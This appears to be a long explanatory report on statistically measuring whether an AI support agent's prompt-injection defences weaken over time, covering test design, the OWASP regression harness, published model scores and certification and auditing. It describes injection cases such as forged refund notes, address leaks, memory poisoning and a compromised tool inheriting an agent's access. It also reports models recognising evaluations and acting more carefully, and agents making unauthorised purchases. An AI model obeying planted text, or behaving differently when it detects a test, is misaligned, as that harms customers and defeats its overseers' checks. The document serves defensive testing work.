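| 2 | 8 | 2 | 188 | 0.11 |

The two rows have identical totals, but the top row's six changes in one direction are better evidence than the bottom row's eight in one direction and two in the other. If each change is treated as a fair coin toss, six heads in six tosses has a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03, while at least eight heads in ten tosses has a two-sided probability of 2 × 56/1,024, or 0.11.

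### Why each case needs several attempts

Suppose the agent has not changed, eight of the 200 attacks each work half the time, and the rest never work. The assessors would expect four successes in each round, but on average four of the eight attacks would give a different result in the second round than in the first.

McNemar's test allows for chance flips between rounds, so it remains valid with one attempt per case. But the flips still hide real changes, and an engineer who investigates a "new success" may be investigating a chance result. With five attempts per round, an attack that works half the time succeeds at least once in 97% of rounds, so its result is much more stable. An attack that works one time in ten does so in only 41% of rounds, so it needs more attempts, perhaps 20.

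Recording only whether an attack ever worked can also hide a change. Case PA-16, the delivery-note attack, revealed an address in 2 of 20 attempts. If it now does so in 9 of 20, it counts as having worked in both rounds and does not affect the result of McNemar's test. Fisher's test on the attempts, however, gives a p-value of about 0.03.

To use all the attempts, the assessors can calculate the change in success rate for each case and average the changes. They then swap the two rounds' results at random within each case, thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled average is at least as large as the real one. This is the same kind of permutation test used to detect a silently changed model.

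### How many cases a round needs

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the test was too small. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size. For two separate samples, a significance level of 5% and power of 80%, the number of cases per round is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) ) / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% requires 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases per round. With 200 cases, the shop would detect that rise only about one time in five. The rate would have to rise to about 8% for the shop to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

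Matching cases can save a lot of work if the results are stable. If 2% of the attacks start to work and none stop working, about 400 cases are enough. If many results change in both directions, matching saves almost nothing, which is another reason to repeat attempts.

The shop can repair a fault without waiting for a statistically significant result. If a case that never used to leak an address now does so in several of 20 attempts, the engineers should fix it, regardless of the total number of failures. They need a significant result to decide whether the agent as a whole has weakened, for example before they blame a new model and pay to replace it.

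### Testing month after month

A single comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the shop repeats the comparison every month, the chance of at least one false alarm grows, so it needs methods designed for repeated comparisons.

A control chart, which factories use to monitor defects, plots each round's rate against a fixed limit. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate:

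2% + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200) = 4.97%

Ten successes in 200 just cross the limit. If the rate is still 2%, about one round in 130 crosses it by chance. If the rate has doubled to 4%, each round has a 28% chance of crossing it, so the chart takes three or four rounds on average to show the increase.

Ten successes trigger an alarm on the chart but did not in the test on separate samples, because the chart's limit is calculated as if the 2% success rate were known exactly. The shop estimated that rate from only four successes. If the true rate was 3.5% all along, about one round in six would cross the limit without any change in the agent. The shop should run several baseline rounds before it sets the limit.

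The developers of Praxen, an open-source tool that uses a language model to review agents' code, follow a similar rule for its regression tests. They run each of 12 test agents three times before setting a new baseline, because scores on a five-point scale typically vary by up to 0.3 to 0.5 between runs. They also set a new baseline when they change the reviewing model.

The formula for the limit assumes new cases in every round. If the shop reruns the same 200 cases, the rate varies less. In the extreme case, the same four attacks always work and the other 196 never do, so a fifth success would be a real change. For a fixed set, it is better to base the limit on how much the rate varied across the baseline rounds.

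A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at catching a small rise that lasts. The assessors choose a reference value between the normal count and the count they want to detect. If 4 successes is normal and 8 is worrying, they might choose 6. After each round, they add the number of successes to the running sum and subtract 6, resetting the sum to zero if it falls below zero. They raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, which in this example is also 6.

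| Round | Successes in 200 | Running sum | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | No alarm | Alarm |

With these settings, the CUSUM detects a doubling about as quickly as the control chart does, but raises a false alarm only about once in 400 rounds.

Teams that test continuously can use a sequential test to check the results after every case. To compare a rate of 4% with the old rate of 2%, the assessors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 2 (0.04/0.02) after each success and by about 0.98 (0.96/0.98) after each failure. If the rate is still 2%, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however many times they check. Ten successes in 200 fresh cases give a score of just over 20, and four give about 0.3. This test also relies on a well-measured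 baseline.

Checking many risks also increases the number of false alarms. Ten of the 12 rows in the support agent's coverage table are applicable. If the shop tests each of them every month at the 5% level, it runs 120 tests a year and can expect about six false alarms even if the agent never changes. It could lower the threshold for each row to 0.5%, but then it would need about 1,930 cases instead of 1,140 to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. To use fewer cases, it could instead retest only the flagged rows with new attempts and raise an alarm only if the second result agrees.

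Developers face the same choice when they compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document for a model release, compares forecast rates of disallowed content in several categories. It uses Fisher's test with a 10% significance threshold and states that it does not correct for multiple comparisons. At that threshold, ten unchanged categories would produce about one false alarm on average. This is reasonable for deciding which categories to examine more closely, as long as nobody treats each flag as an established change.

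### Other reasons for a changed rate

Even if chance is an unlikely explanation, the agent may not be to blame. The rate can change for at least eight reasons:

| What changed | How it could affect the rate | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new release follows planted text more often | Run the old release on the same cases |
| Instructions | Someone reworded the privacy rule | Restore the old text |
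| Tools | The order lookup now returns phone numbers, so there is more to steal | Restore the old tool and compare permissions |
| Filter | The new version lets through text that it used to stop | Send the attack texts straight to both versions |
| Judge | The new judge counts a vague hint as a leaked address | Have both judges score the same saved records |
| Test environment | The test mail server cuts long emails short, so attacks never arrive | Confirm that the hostile text reached the model |
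| Leaked attacks | The provider trained its model on attacks like these | Compare the old attacks with unpublished ones of the same kind |
| Test recognition | The model notices that the shop is artificial and acts more carefully | Repeat the attack in a more realistic setting |

Faults in the test environment are easy to overlook because they can produce plausible numbers. OpenAI published scores for health questions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised them on 22 September because of a misconfiguration. A defence that remembers past attacks can also distort a repeated test. Le and colleagues' defence adds a new rule after each harmful success, so a second run of the same attacks would partly test its memory. They start each benchmark with an empty memory, and the shop would have to do the same once its agent keeps summaries.

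Testing a model on attacks it saw in training makes it look more secure than it is. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to attack its models in training and to measure how well they resist. A high score shows that a model resists GPT-Red, but other attackers may be more successful. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra are fairer because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

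It is harder to rule out that the model recognised the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time. For the support agent, the assessors could start by removing obvious clues, such as customers called "Test User 3" or an order history in which every order is a day old. If the same attack then works more often, the earlier success rate was probably too low. But a model may recognise a test from clues that nobody thought of, so an unchanged rate doesn't rule out recognition.

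### Changing one component at a time

Suppose the shop installed a new model, new instructions and a new filter between the two rounds. The assessors can find the cause in this order, which starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Have the old judge and the new judge score the saved records of both rounds. If the old judge finds only four successes in the new round, the agent may not have changed at all.
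2. Run the complete old agent in today's test environment. If about ten attacks now succeed, the cause is in the environment or in something that the shop didn't record, such as a silent change by the provider.
3. If the old agent still gives about four, replace one component with its new version and run the cases again. Put the old version back before trying the next component.
4. Start again from the complete new agent and put back one old component at a time.
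5. Repeat the most suspicious comparison with more attempts and with cases that played no part in the search.

The fourth step is necessary because components can affect each other. For example, the new filter may let through forged notes that the old one stopped, and only the new model may act on them. Using either new component alone would then leave the count near four, but using both would raise it to ten. With three components, these runs cover all eight combinations of old and new.

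OpenAI published figures that show such an interaction. It gave models difficult office tasks with ambiguous instructions and counted unauthorised transactions, such as purchases the user had not approved. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the model should ask the user before acting.

| Unauthorised transactions | Without the policy | With the policy |
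|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Suppose a company replaced the agent in the top-left cell with the one in the bottom-right cell, lowering the rate by 33.7 percentage points. Giving the old agent only the new model would lower the rate by 31.2 points, and giving it only the policy would lower it by 30.6, so each change would seem to account for nearly all of the fall. But removing the policy from the new agent would raise the rate by only 2.5 points, and restoring the old model would raise it by only 3.1. A team that measured the changes from only one of these agents would badly misjudge the value of each.

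The fifth step guards against a selection effect. If the assessors rerun only the six attacks that were new successes, some will fail because their earlier success was due to chance. An engineer who had just restored the old filter might conclude that it had fixed the problem. The assessors should therefore run new attempts on the same cases against both versions.

This procedure requires access to the old versions of the system's parts. The shop can store its own instructions and software, but a provider may retire the old model. If that happens, the assessors can still test the other parts and attribute to the model any change in the results that those parts don't explain.

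### The OWASP harness, from scenario to verdict

Teams can automate the fixed set of tests so that it runs after every change. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is an early-stage, open-source program for this purpose. It turns known ways of abusing an agent into repeatable tests, because small changes to instructions, models, tools, memory or approval steps can bring back old failures unnoticed.

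A test begins with a scenario file. For the support agent, the file might contain a customer's email asking where a parcel is, and an order record with a forged refund approval in the delivery note. The file marks the note as untrusted and lists the tools the agent may use for this task, such as order lookup, and those it may not, such as refunds.

The harness sends the scenario to the agent and gets back a trace, which lists the messages, the tool calls and other recorded events. It then checks the trace against the scenario's assertions, the conditions that must hold. OWASP has implemented four kinds in version 0.1.0:

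- The agent calls no forbidden tool and, if there is a list of allowed tools, nothing outside it.
- The agent records the goal it is pursuing, and that goal matches the expected one.
- Certain marked text, such as an invented customer's address, appears nowhere in the trace.
- The agent sends nothing to recipients outside an approved list.

Each assertion gets a result, and the scenario as a whole gets one of four verdicts: pass, fail, error or not run. The developer can have the program stop a software release if the verdict is fail or error.

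The harness includes two small demonstration agents. One fails because it obeys the planted text and sends an email, and the other passes because it treats the text as data. Any team should keep a pair like this, since a test is broken if the vulnerable agent passes it.

A "not run" verdict doesn't stop a release. One of OWASP's example scenarios includes a check for leaked secrets that nobody has written yet, so its overall verdict can be "not run" even when the other checks pass. A team that looked only at whether the release went ahead might believe that the leaked-secrets check had passed. The harness also relies on the trace that the agent's software returns. If that software fails to log a refund, the harness can't detect the refund, so the shop would still have to look at the payment log.

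The check on marked text can be both too strict and too lenient. If the trace includes the results of order lookups, the scenario fails as soon as the agent opens the stranger's order, even if the reply reveals nothing. The check also passes a reply that paraphrases the address.

The larger problem is that a single run shows only whether an attack succeeded that time, not how often it succeeds. Even if an update raised PA-16's success rate from 10% to 45%, a single run would still pass more than half the time.

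Single runs also produce false alarms. If the shop has 50 scenarios and each attack works 2% of the time, at least one scenario fails in 64% of full runs, even when nothing has changed. Engineers will soon start rerunning the tests until everything passes, discarding the evidence from the failed runs.

The shop can avoid both problems by running each scenario 20 times and setting a limit on the number of failures. For PA-16, it might stop a release at six or more failures. That rule would wrongly stop about 1% of releases if the failure rate stayed at 10%, and would catch a rise to 45% about 94% of the time. Staying below the limit does not make the leak acceptable, because the rule only detects whether a known weakness has grown. One run is usually enough to test a limit that ordinary software enforces, such as the 100-dollar refund cap.

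OWASP states that its harness is neither a benchmark nor a guarantee that an agent is secure.

### Changes that developers have measured

The GPT-5.6 card has the clearest published series of prompt injection results. OpenAI ran two fixed sets of known attacks on successive models. One set hid instructions in data from connected services, and the other put stronger attacks in search results and the output of other tools. The highest possible score is 1.

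| Model | Connected services | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The models became better at resisting these attacks. But the series ends there because OpenAI dropped both tests from the GPT-6 Astra card in September, saying that recent models had saturated them. OpenAI instead reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

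GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had a perfect score on the connected-services test and a 27% failure rate on another. A company that used only the first test would have seen no room for improvement. The Gray Swan comparison may also reflect a change in safeguards as well as a change in model, since OpenAI says the Astra version had its safeguards on but doesn't say the same of Sol.

Which model looks more secure can depend on the test. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest. On search and function-calling, Luna scored 0.897, slightly worse than Sol. Against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, Luna did better: 2.94% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If the shop switched from Sol to Luna, one test would show a small improvement in security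 and the other a small decline.

A newer model isn't always safer. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October. If the test was the same as in September, GPT-6 Sol failed against 2.87% of indirect attacks, almost 14 times the rate for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a few weeks earlier.

Anthropic's figures are harder to compare over time. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, according to an Anthropic document from February 2026. In June, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), citing the safety document for Claude Fable 5, reported that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% of the time against Fable 5. The rise from zero to 2.09% would indicate weaker security only if Anthropic had used the same attacker, scenarios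 and counting method in both documents. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which suggests an improvement, is sounder because both numbers come from one document.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6, though it based this partly on a new benchmark.

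A defence has weakened in at least one recent case. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that resistance to jailbreaks had regressed. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the two new models refuse. Resistance to jailbreaks differs from resistance to injection, but the case shows that an update can weaken a defence even when the developer is trying to improve it.

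Measurements of one named model before and after an update are rarer. OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.5 Instant at release and after its May and June updates. Its score for safe answers to requests for help with violent crime rose from 0.913 to 0.959 and then 0.967. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covered harmful content rather than attacks on agents. Such comparisons matter because users may not know which version they have. In August, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex ran different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

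OpenAI notes that when a card's table includes older models, their scores come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch. It also warns against comparing these scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, judges and data change. A developer can limit this problem by running one model on both the old and new versions of a test, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra when it updated some of its alignment tests.

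Published figures mostly describe models at release. Nobody appears to have repeated the same attacks over many months on one complete agent, with its own instructions, tools and filter. It is therefore unknown how quickly a typical agent's defences weaken, or whether they usually weaken at all. The shop has no published rate of change to rely on and will have to measure its own.

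## When to retest, and who should do it

Nobody has published how quickly an agent's defences weaken, so the shop can't look up the right interval between rounds of testing. It can test on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, or after events that might have changed the risk.

The cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) advise a mixture of the two. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), calls for regular security assessments, including penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed at the behaviour of agents, but gives no interval. The agencies also want operators to evaluate agents continuously and use the results to decide when to give an agent more scope and when to take autonomy or access away. After a bad retest, the shop might therefore lower the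 refund cap while it looks for a repair.

In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments under an identity that looks legitimate in the logs. A review after any of the later integrations could have caught the excessive access.

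### Events that call for a retest

For the support agent, the shop could list in advance which risks each kind of change reopens:

| Change | Risks to retest | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or signs that the provider changed it silently | Every risk that the model's behaviour helps prevent, including goal hijack (ASI01) and data leaks | The full fixed set, then fresh attacks |
| New tool that changes delivery addresses | Tool misuse (ASI02), privilege abuse (ASI03), code execution (ASI05), and supply chain (ASI04) if an outsider wrote it | A forged request to redirect a stranger's parcel |
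| Refund cap raised to 500 dollars | Tool misuse (ASI02), and the accepted risk of false refunds | An open request for 600 dollars, which the payment software should reject |
| Memory of past conversations | Memory poisoning (ASI06), goal hijack (ASI01), leaks between customers | A harmless planted instruction, followed by a later conversation |
| Product reviews as a new data source | Goal hijack (ASI01), context poisoning (ASI06) | Existing attacks, moved into a review |
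| A second agent that writes to order records | Inter-agent communication (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08) | A false delivery update |
| Employee approval for refunds above 50 dollars | Human-agent trust (ASI09) | A false claim that the agent might present as verified |
| Published attack | Any risk it could bring about through an entry point the agent has | A version adapted to the shop |
| Incident or near miss | The risk that occurred, and others that share its entry point | The original attack and new variations |

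Adding a defence can also reopen a risk. Once employees have to approve the larger refunds, an attacker has a reason to make the agent's summary persuasive, and a busy employee may approve whatever the agent recommends.

Near misses are easy to ignore because nobody loses anything. Suppose the payment log records a rejected 500-dollar refund that the agent requested after reading a forged email. The refund cap worked, but the agent followed a stranger's instructions, and the same email asking for 90 dollars might have succeeded. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to set criteria for near misses as well as incidents. Their advice concerns uninstructed behaviour, but it applies equally well to attacks.

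After an incident, the same three agencies advise verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. The shop would switch off refunds, make the repair, and retest before switching refunds back on. The retest needs new variations because, according to *Agent Security RFI*, which compares agents with traditional software, it is hard to confirm that a repair to an agent works in other contexts, even after retraining.

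Researchers publish too many attacks for the shop to test them all. It can skip attacks that need something the agent lacks, such as a code tool, and adapt the rest to its own emails and order records.

Engineers may also reword the agent's instructions every week. A full round of testing each time would be wasteful, but an automated run of the relevant fixed cases takes little effort. The shop still needs scheduled rounds, because several small changes can add up to a large one and attackers can improve even when nothing changes at the shop.

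### How long a weakening goes unnoticed

The average delay before a calendar round catches a weakening depends on the number of days between rounds, *T*, and the chance *q* that a single round detects it:

1. The weakening starts at a random moment between two rounds, so the next round is *T*/2 days away on average.
2. Each round detects it with probability *q*, so detection takes 1/*q* rounds on average.
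3. The first of these rounds comes after *T*/2 days, and each of the remaining 1/*q* − 1 adds *T* days.

The average delay is therefore:

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

With rounds every 90 days, the average delay is about 68 days if *q* is 0.8 and 135 days if *q* is 0.5. Even a perfect test would leave an average delay of 45 days. With one round a year and *q* at 0.8, the average is 274 days.

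Some weakenings last much longer than the average. If *q* is 0.5, three quarterly rounds in a row miss one in eight weakenings, which then last at least 270 days.

The formula assumes that the weakening stays the same size until a round detects it, that results arrive immediately, and that nobody notices the problem in any other way. It also assumes that every round has the same independent chance of detecting the weakening. This is the least realistic assumption if the shop always runs the same cases, because a set with no case that exploits the weakness will miss it every time.

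Suppose half of all weakenings are easy to detect, with a 90% chance of being caught in each round of tests, and the other half are hard, with a 10% chance. The easy ones take 55 days to catch on average and the hard ones 855, so the overall average is 455 days. Calculating the delay from the average *q* of 0.5 would give only 135 days. Running the fixed set of tests more often would hardly help with weaknesses it can't detect, but new attacks might.

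The assumption about random timing fails for changes that the shop makes itself, because those weakenings begin on release day. If the shop also tests each release before launch, it has a chance *q* of catching the problem before any customer meets it. Only the remaining share, 1 − *q*, has to wait for the calendar:

(1 − *q*) × *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

At 90 days and a *q* of 0.8, the average exposure falls from 68 days to about 14, but it stays at 68 days for changes the provider makes silently.

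The delay matters most for harm that nobody would otherwise notice. An employee who checks the refund log every week may spot a run of false refunds long before the next round of tests. A customer whose address leaked may never find out, so the shop has more reason to retest often for leaks.

### More rounds or more cases

The shop can shorten the delay by testing more often or by running more cases per round, which raises *q*. Halving the interval to 45 days or raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 would each reduce the average delay from 135 days to 68.

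The better choice depends on the size of the weakening. Suppose the shop can afford about 2,400 cases a year and compares each round with a baseline of the same size. The standard calculation for two separate samples gives these average delays:

| Plan | Attack success rises from 2% to 8% | Attack success rises from 2% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 600 cases every 90 days, 5% significance level | 45 days | 125 days |
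| 200 cases every 30 days, 5% significance level | 23 days | 124 days |
| 200 cases every 30 days, 1.7% significance level | 31 days | 255 days |

Small monthly rounds are better at finding a large weakening, because 200 cases are usually enough to detect it. For a small weakening, the monthly and quarterly plans appear equally good at the 5% level, but the monthly plan produces three times as many false alarms. The stricter level in the last row removes the difference in false alarms, but the monthly plan then takes twice as long as the quarterly one to detect a small weakening. An organization worried about both large and small weakenings could run a small automated set every month and a much larger round once or twice a year.

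### AIUC-1, a certificate with quarterly tests

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents that combines an annual audit with more frequent tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded startup, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six domains (safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society). AIUC links these controls to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list. The support agent would be a natural candidate, since CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* recommends the scheme for agents that deal with customers or can access confidential data.

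A certificate covers a specific AI system or product, as explained in *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent. The audit firm Sensiba describes a first stage that defines which agent to assess, reviews its architecture and sets the evidence requirements. Some controls are optional, and a consultant's listing on AWS offers help drafting a scoping document that names the optional controls a company has chosen. Two certified agents may therefore have met different sets of controls.

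According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AIUC's team next helps the company close gaps in its policies and technical defences. AIUC then tests the system in production for problems including prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, hallucinations and harmful outputs. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, reports that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British standards body's part as an audit of operational controls, including governance and policies. According to Fin, the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks.

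Sensiba also says that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. That is a lot of testing, but a buyer should ask how many prompts covered each kind of failure. If 3,000 prompts were split equally among five kinds, 600 would test prompt injection. Even if all 600 attacks failed and were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of prompt injection would be about 0.5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 failed attacks.

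The certificate is valid for 12 months, but Fin states that keeping it requires technical tests at least every three months. If each quarterly test has an 80% chance of catching a particular weakening, it will go unnoticed for about 68 days on average. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

As Fin describes it, the three-month rule covers only whether the tests take place. Buyers also need to know whether AIUC suspends the certificate if the agent fails a test, how long the company has to make repairs, and whether customers hear about the failure. Failure is clearly possible at the audit stage, because the consultant on AWS offers to check that clients have dealt with earlier adverse or qualified findings. Buyers should also ask why any controls were left out.

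AIUC revises the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba. This should help it keep up with new attacks, but it makes results harder to compare over time.

### Who gains from a strict test

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, makes two criticisms of AIUC-1 that also apply to SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's general security controls. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so vendors can choose what they submit, including which tools and data flows. The shop could certify a version of its agent without the order lookup, and a hurried buyer might assume the certificate covered the whole system.

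The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Vendors briefly had no choice of auditor for AIUC-1, as the AWS listing showed only one accredited auditor in February 2026, presumably Schellman, which Zeltser names as the first. As more auditors are accredited, vendors will have more choice and each auditor will have more reason to be lenient.

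Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas separate organizations accredit the bodies that certify companies under ISO 42001. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

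AIUC also helps companies close their gaps before it tests the result, so its testers may be judging fixes their colleagues recommended. By contrast, the AWS listing says that an auditor can't provide preparatory services for an audit, and Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor only.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused a loss. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, did not insure the bonds they rated. The strength of this incentive depends on how the expected cost of extra claims compares with the revenue lost by being strict. Suppose a lax test adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $1 million claim, which gives the insurer an expected cost of $10,000 a year. If a strict test would drive away a client worth $30,000 a year, the insurer still earns more by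 being lenient. If the possible claim were $10 million, the expected cost would rise to $100,000 a year, and the insurer would earn more by being strict.

The founders' argument is therefore strongest for insured agents that could cause large losses which the victim can prove. It is weak for the support agent, whose refunds are small and whose leaked addresses might never lead to a claim. It doesn't apply to a company that takes the certificate without the insurance. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing how often certified agents lead to claims and how those agents scored.

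### Testers inside and outside the organisation

Governments have started to recommend outside assessors. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to partner with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson summarises the auditors' task as assessing the companies' controls and how they monitor agents during tests (*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). The Five Eyes agencies also recommend regular third-party reviews of "privileged architectures", roughly the parts of a system with powerful access.

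The US guidance is voluntary. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its press release, however, NSA (2026) encourages every organisation using the technology to adopt the practices. A shop with a small refund agent can follow the advice about outside testers without needing to adopt all ten practices.

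Internal testers usually have better access. The shop's engineers can read the code and the filter's rules, and can run the fixed cases on the day of a change, while an outside firm may need weeks to agree on a contract. The shop can give outsiders its code under a confidentiality agreement, but restricted access can also be useful, since a tester with only an email account is in much the same position as a dishonest customer. Neither group can see inside the commercial model.

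The two groups also tend to know different things. The engineers know that delivery notes bypass the filter, while an outside specialist has probably attacked many more agents. But being an outsider doesn't guarantee skill. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. Those firms might know more about networks and less about models. Anyone's experience is also of limited value because, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

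The shop can measure the testers' skill directly by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the agent and counting how many they find. The fraction found is an estimate of *q*. If they find four of five, the estimate is 0.8, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.38 to 0.96. With quarterly rounds, the average delay could then be from about 50 to 195 days. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones, so the estimate is probably too high.

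NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls before deployment, but would allow AI systems to do so only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. The shop should therefore keep AI testers away from the real payment system.

Outside testers are generally more independent, but a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy on its client. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discusses who audits the AI auditors, but has a commercial interest in the answer because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services. The shop could reduce the pressure on an outside firm by agreeing the fee before the tests, paying it whatever the result, and having someone other than the agent's owner choose the firm. Its internal testers should report to somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on launching the agent.

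Independent testing is of limited use to the public if the findings stay secret. An employee may be unable to publish a bad result, but an outside firm's contract can forbid publication too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans for auditing AI companies are premature because the companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about humans losing control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist. The shop's problem is easier because another team can check a claim such as "None of 300 different cases produced a false refund."

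The shop could reasonably have its engineers run the fixed cases after every change and hire outsiders to develop new attacks twice a year. The outsiders could also rerun a random 20 of the engineers' cases using the saved configuration. If the engineers had recorded no successful attacks but several worked in the rerun, the shop would have to find out whether the agent had changed or the engineers had missed something.
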